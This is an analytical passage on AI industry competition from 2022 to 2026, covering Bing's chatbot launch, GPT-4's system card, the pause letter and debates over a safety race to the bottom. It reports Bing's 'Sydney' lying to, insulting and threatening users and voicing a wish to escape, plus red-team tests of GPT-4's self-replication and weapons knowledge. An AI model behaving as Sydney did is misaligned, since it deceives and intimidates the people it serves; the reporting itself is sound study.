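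Those words, which people have often quoted as a simple taunt, came from an interview in which Nadella also explained what he hoped to gain from the competition (Patel, *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*). He argued that if several search engines shared the market more evenly, publishers would receive visitors from more places, advertisers would pay better prices, and users would get better products. He also had a commercial reason. Bing was profitable but had a tiny share of the market, so each new user would add to Microsoft's profit, while Google would have to defend every user and all of its profit margin.

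In the two-company games described earlier, both players face the same payoffs, but Nadella was describing a contest in which Microsoft and Google faced different ones. Microsoft had little to lose in search if its chatbot embarrassed it, and a good deal to gain if Google had to respond with an expensive product of its own. A company in that position may prefer the race to a truce. That counts against calling the episode a race to the bottom, since the term implies that all the rivals would rather have kept the old standard. But Nadella was talking about competition in search, and he could want Google to release a chatbot without wanting it to release an unsafe one.

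### Sydney

Within days, users with access to the preview published conversations in which Bing insulted them, lied to them and claimed to have identified its enemies. In the best-known exchange, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. It also told him that he was "not happily married", according to Fortune (2023). The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports that the bot threatened other users and that Microsoft had apparently tested it in Indonesia as well as India.

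Microsoft blamed long conversations, saying it had learned during the preview that very long chats could produce answers that were repetitive, unhelpful or at odds with the tone it intended. It called this "conversational drift". It probably happened because Bing gave the model the recent conversation along with each new question, and a language model continues the text it is given. Once a chat had turned argumentative or romantic, the most likely continuation was often more of the same.

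Microsoft's quick but crude remedy was to limit users to five questions per chat and 50 a day, as International Business Times' *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reports. It soon began raising the limit. The waiting list did some good, because it let Microsoft make the change before most people had access. But Microsoft could have learned about drift from the complaints in India, and a limit on conversation length would have been just as easy to add in January.

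In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, because it would be hard to minimize the chatbot's inaccurate and strange replies. Microsoft went ahead anyway. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) reports that some Microsoft executives had worried about the launch of ChatGPT, too. OpenAI gave them only a few weeks' notice of it while they were building OpenAI's models into Bing. The companies were partners but sold competing chatbots, and each thought the other had moved too soon. It is unclear from the Journal's account how forcefully OpenAI warned Microsoft, and Altman appeared on stage with Nadella at the Bing launch.

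### The Schillace email and the end of the ethics team

In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about anything they could fix later. He argued that when the industry turns to a new kind of technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first", and that the gap can be just weeks. The Times saw the email and quoted it in its April investigation.

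The email is direct evidence that a Microsoft executive used competition as a reason to postpone repairs. Schillace believed that being first brought a very large advantage, and Askell and colleagues expected companies to cut corners on safety under that condition. It is less clear which repairs he had in mind. Software companies routinely ship products with minor bugs, and postponing only what can be fixed later need not mean postponing safety work. But a company in a hurry has to guess which faults can be fixed later. Shortening Bing's conversations, which Microsoft could do overnight, would not undo the effects of bad advice that a user had already followed. Schillace was one executive among many, and he wrote a month after Bing's launch, so his email cannot explain the decision to launch.

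The remaining members of the Ethics and Society team had kept working through the winter. In December, John Montgomery, an AI executive, had told them by email that their work was vital and that more teams would need their help. After Bing's launch, they wrote that they still worried users might come to depend on the chatbot, believe its mistakes, or take it for a person because it called itself "I" and used emojis. Microsoft laid off the team in mid-March.

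Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. She told the Times that six years of work on the subject had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully" and that its commitment to responsible AI "remains steadfast". The headcount is fair evidence that Microsoft had not stopped caring about the subject. A specialist inside a product group may have more influence than one in a central team, but also answers to managers who want the product finished. Even so, Microsoft had now lost the small group whose job was to raise objections in the Bing team's meetings. Microsoft had dispersed most of that team in October, before ChatGPT's launch, so the launch did not start the team's breakup.

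### GPT-4 and its warning about racing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on it. Some of the public had therefore been using a version of GPT-4 for five weeks before its official release.

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The model had finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI said it spent six months before the launch on safety research, risk assessment and revision. It hired about 50 outside academics and experts to probe the model for weaknesses. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) describes how one of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest a new nerve agent. The card includes pairs of answers from before and after this work. In one, a user asked for jokes for a roast of a friend's boyfriend, a Muslim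 who used a wheelchair. The early model wrote several offensive jokes, while the released model declined and offered to help with friendlier ones.

OpenAI also had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money without human help. The centre found GPT-4 ineffective at this, but it did not have the final version of the model and could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and the further training.

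OpenAI was worried about what it called acceleration risk, which included "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms and faster progress towards powerful AI. It said this was one of the reasons it spent six months on safety work before GPT-4's release. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect the risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. On publicity, it said it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet helps only so much when a product offers people something new and easy to use. ChatGPT, which it had released as a modest research preview, is the obvious example.

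The forecast does not prove that OpenAI should have waited. The forecasters estimated the effect on the race, and a company could accept their estimate but still think that the benefits of release, including what it would learn from users, outweighed that effect. OpenAI also described its forecasting method as experimental. By March, a delay would have done less than it might have the previous autumn, because ChatGPT was already popular and Bing already used a version of GPT-4.

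Even so, the card is unusual evidence because OpenAI was writing about its own product. OpenAI identified the risk of a race to the bottom, asked experts how to reduce it, and then did not follow one of their main suggestions. It also held back the finished model for six months, much longer than the two weeks that executives gave staff to launch ChatGPT. OpenAI's caution over GPT-4 was genuine, though Microsoft's early launch made it less valuable.

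### What Bing gained

Microsoft gained very little from its gamble on search. At the time of the launch, Google had around 93% of the world's search market and Bing slightly over 3%, according to Statcounter figures that Bove cites. When Nadella testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google in October 2023, the judge asked whether AI might weaken Google's position. Nadella said Google's advantages would remain and AI might even strengthen them. He attributed his February optimism to "exuberance" and spoke of perhaps turning a 3% share into 3.5%, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

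Nadella told the court that searching on Google was as much a part of people's mornings as brushing their teeth. Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, called his testimony a great performance. Nadella had a reason to sound defeated, since a confident account of Bing's prospects would have helped Google argue that it faced real competition. But his account was consistent with the market figures, which showed that Bing was still a minor search engine eight months after the new Bing launched. This counts against Schillace's theory that the company that starts first wins.

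Pichai answered Nadella's "dance" remark in a 2024 Bloomberg interview, saying that one way to go wrong was to listen to the noise outside and dance to someone else's music. He implied that Google had avoided this, which is a generous account of early 2023, when it had reassigned staff and set a hundred-day deadline for Bard. His answer is more convincing as a reply to Microsoft. Google had begun its emergency response in December 2022 and announced Bard the day before Nadella presented the new Bing, so to the extent that it was reacting to a competitor, that competitor was mostly OpenAI.

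## The pause letter and the dispute over a race to the bottom

While Google, Microsoft and OpenAI competed over chatbots, a large group of researchers and executives asked them to stop building stronger models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, the day after Google opened Bard, but it reached the public about a week later. Mathews (2023) wrote in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* on 30 March that the letter had appeared the day before.

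The signers complained of an "out-of-control race" to build and release increasingly powerful AI systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that labs followed them. The signers also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signers replied that this point had already come.

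More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by 30 March. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and its website later showed 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the institute then began verifying new signers, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The real signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the writer Yuval Noah Harari and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of how AI companies might race to the bottom, also signed, as did three research scientists at Google's DeepMind and Emad Mostaque, whose company, Stability AI, built generative AI.

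Elon Musk was the most famous signer and the one whose motives people questioned most. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that his foundation was a major donor to the institute. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, said Musk and others wanted a pause so that they could catch up. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that Musk had bought thousands of processors for his own AI project. A pause could have helped him, since he would have been free to build anything up to GPT-4's level. That possible advantage shows why the other signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but it doesn't mean they were wrong about the danger.

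### What the pause would have changed

That winter's disputes were about releasing models that already existed. Google's reviewers objected to releasing Bard, which ran on a small version of LaMDA, and Microsoft had put an early GPT-4 into Bing. The pause would have affected neither product. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop using systems already on the market.

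If every lab had agreed to the pause at once, it would have put more pressure on Google, which was trying to catch up, than on OpenAI, which was ahead. ChatGPT, Bing and Bard would have stayed online, and OpenAI could have kept adding features to GPT-4. OpenAI might have had nothing to stop. Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5, and in May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Google was developing Gemini, which it hoped would be its most powerful model yet, and would have had to keep it at or below GPT-4's level.

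A pause would have done more if it had come before GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If the labs had agreed that spring to train nothing stronger than GPT-3.5, Microsoft would have had no GPT-4 to test in India or build into Bing. ChatGPT and the first version of Bard could still have come out, because neither needed a stronger model. A pause in training limits what companies can release a year or so later, but does little about a rush that has already begun.

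There is still a good economic reason to step in before training. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that a company recovers much of the enormous cost of a leading model in the few months before competitors match it, so every week of delay is expensive (quoted in Willison, 2026). It is probably easier to persuade a company not to start than to leave a finished product unsold. The shared safety rules might also have applied to later releases, if the labs had managed to write them in six months. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio doubted that six months was enough to find all the solutions but thought society had to start somewhere.

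The limit was also unclear. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had forced out of its AI ethics team two years earlier, told Reuters that she could not tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute suggested using the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, and better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same computation. Labs would have had to settle where the limit lay before anyone could verify compliance.

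### Pichai's answer

Asked about the letter on the Hard Fork podcast, Pichai said its spirit was good but he didn't see how a pause would work. When the hosts suggested he could email his engineers, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). He saw no way to pause effectively "without getting governments involved".

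Whether he was right depends on which of the two games described at the start Google was playing. Pichai's appeal to governments fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, where promises have no effect and someone outside has to change the payoffs. In the assurance game, a company rushes only because it fears its rival will, so a promise that rivals could check, which the signers had asked for, might be enough.

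Pichai could have found out more by offering to pause if OpenAI and Microsoft did the same, but he made no such offer in the interview. He may have thought that nobody could check such a promise, or he may not have wanted a pause on any terms. Competition law is a further excuse, since rivals who agree to hold back products risk trouble with regulators unless a government approves.

Two weeks later, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". By its own account, Google's main competitor was therefore already doing what the signers wanted. But Google had little reason to rely on this. The Decoder pointed out that in February, Morgan Stanley had inferred from Nvidia's sales of graphics processors that GPT-5's training was under way. Outsiders could not tell which account was right, and without a way to verify Altman's statement, it could not settle Pichai's question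 even if it was sincere.

### Altman's objections and the critics of the letter

Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He called an earlier draft "sort of silly" for saying that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He agreed with parts of the argument and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 before releasing it.

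Altman's most interesting complaint was that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" with safety issues that the signers had left out. He probably meant plugins, which let the model search the web, run code and use other companies' services. The criticism is fair, because connecting a model to more tools can make it more dangerous even if its ability stays the same, and a limit on training does not cover that. But OpenAI was adding these tools itself, and Altman did not suggest pausing that work instead.

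The letter also drew criticism from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper on large language models the institute had cited in support of it. That paper had led to Gebru's and Mitchell's departure from Google. Coldewey (2023) reported in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* that the four accused the signers of dwelling on hypothetical risks and ignoring "the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today", such as exploited workers, stolen data and power concentrated in fewer hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* stressed that harm follows from the acts of people and corporations.

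The signers mentioned present concerns such as propaganda and lost jobs, and they too wanted companies to be liable for harm, but their one urgent request concerned models that did not yet exist. Gebru and her colleagues' remedy, a law making companies answer for their chatbots' output, fits the events of early 2023 better because it would have applied to Bing's threats and Bard's scuba advice. It would do less about the institute's main worry, a future model whose first serious failure could not be undone.

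Gebru and her colleagues also rejected the idea that the companies were trapped, describing the race as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This matters because trapped executives deserve help getting out, whereas a regulator needs to stop those who are choosing profit. Both descriptions can be true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since each company chooses to rush but all would gain from a rule against it.

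### The case that it was a race to the bottom

Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, made the most specific version of the argument in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), written with colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper studies costly signals, meaning statements or actions that would harm the sender if it broke its word. It argues that GPT-4's system card, which set out the model's dangers, failed to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. According to the paper, ChatGPT made competitors try to speed up or get around their own safety reviews, and Google's "Green Lane" is the example it gives. It describes the result as strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

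This argument cites a relevant event, since the company changed its rules soon after a rival's release. But the event is weaker evidence of how much the change mattered, because a faster review is not necessarily a laxer one. Jen Gennai's remarks about accepting lower scores on fairness, which Bloomberg had published that April, support the argument better than the Green Lane does.

Toner and her colleagues contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable, and they praised it for avoiding "frantic corner-cutting". Anthropic gave up a chance to be first but stopped waiting once others had moved. This behavior fits an assurance game and suggests that at least one lab would have preferred everyone to hold back.

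Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind language models, blamed Microsoft for the race. After leaving Google in the spring of 2023, he told the New York Times that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, a remark Fortune (2023) also reported. He said Google began racing to release similar technology after Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing and threatened Google's main business. But Google had started its emergency response in December 2022, two months before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Hinton's broader point, that a careful company hurried because of a competitor, does not depend on which competitor it was. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* also quotes him as saying that "Google has acted very responsibly", so he was criticising the competition more than his former employer.

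Six months after the pause letter, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but "were trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". He concluded that "no company can pause alone". His evidence was his conversations with those executives, which concerned training stronger models more than launching Bing or Bard.

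If Tegmark's account is accurate, it is some evidence that all the companies would have preferred to keep the old standard, which is the hardest of the three tests set out earlier. But he did not name the executives, and executives risk nothing by telling a campaigner in private that they would love to pause. Bengio had a similar impression. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that the less cautious companies had gained an advantage since ChatGPT, and that he suspected many people in the industry hoped for rules to level the playing field.

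Some executives went further in public. In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 other signers. Signing is good evidence that they were willing to be seen taking the danger seriously, but weak evidence that they wanted to slow down, because the statement committed them to nothing and was hardly a costly signal by CSET's definition.

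Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, also called the competition a race to the bottom. She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them. That was true of Bard and Bing, but also of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released before Google or Microsoft had a generally available rival. Releasing a poorly understood product is risky, but it takes further evidence to show that competition lowered standards.

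### The case against

Much of what happened was ordinary competition. Companies hurry to match a rival's popular product, as they do with phones and cars, but people don't usually call that a race to the bottom, and speed alone would not justify the term here. The better evidence is that Google's head of responsible innovation told her staff to accept lower scores and gave the pace of releases as the reason. The term fits Microsoft less well, because it skipped a safety review and broke up most of an ethics team before ChatGPT existed.

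People also wanted these products. ChatGPT had tens of millions of users within about two months, and a longer wait would have deprived them of something useful. Google had kept a capable chatbot from the public for nearly three years, and some of that time may have been wasted. The best reply is that users benefited from having a chatbot, not from companies rushing to check it. A few more weeks of work on Bard would have delayed the benefits only slightly. Some of the possible harm, such as disinformation, also falls on people who never chose to use a chatbot, so users' enthusiasm doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

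Altman argued that releasing imperfect systems helps make them safer. He told an audience at MIT that putting them into the world lets people understand "the upsides and the downsides", and that this was worth it even though OpenAI often embarrassed itself and had to change its mind. The Bing launch partly supports his argument. Microsoft's testers had not prevented the chatbot's behaviour in long conversations, and the company limited their length within days of the public discovering it. However, Microsoft had missed complaints from users in India months earlier. Public use corrects mistakes only if the company is paying attention, and a small trial can often reveal them as well as a large one. The argument also gets weaker as models become more capable, because some failures cannot be corrected afterwards. Altman seemed to accept this when he told the same audience that "the safety bar's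 gotta increase" as capabilities become more serious.

Google's motives complicate the argument that ChatGPT started a race to the bottom. Google's earlier caution protected its reputation and search advertising as well as the public. If it held back its chatbots mainly to protect its business, ChatGPT may have broken up a monopoly while doing little damage to safety. This is a good reason not to treat Google's old policy as a model of responsibility. But whatever Google's reasons, the policy protected people whom its chatbots might have misled. Competition can also most easily destroy the standards that a company keeps because they are profitable, since a rival only has to make them unprofitable.

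The objection does weaken the claim that Google's old standard was the right one. Some of the caution Google gave up may have been excessive, in which case the public lost little. But Google also went ahead despite reviewers' warnings about dangerous advice, a more serious concern than embarrassment.

### What became of the request

No general pause followed. Tegmark told The Guardian that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, but considered it a success because it had made alarm about AI respectable. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and Britain's upcoming AI safety summit. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. He gave governments more credit. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed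 a declaration at the British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue.

Pichai returned to the problem in May 2026, when Hard Fork asked him what Google would do if AI systems began rapidly improving themselves (*Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). He said responsible labs would consult far more widely than their own staff, and added, "We all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2023 he had said a pause needed governments, and in 2026 he still described slowing down as something everyone must do together, but he did not explain how they would manage it. In the same interview he said Google was "a bit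 behind" in AI that carries out long programming tasks and was working hard to catch up.

Hassabis has also warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The article reported that Anthropic had just narrowed when it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Under the revised policy, it would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic had in effect made Pichai's 2023 answer its rule, since a company without a clear lead has to consider what its competitors are doing.
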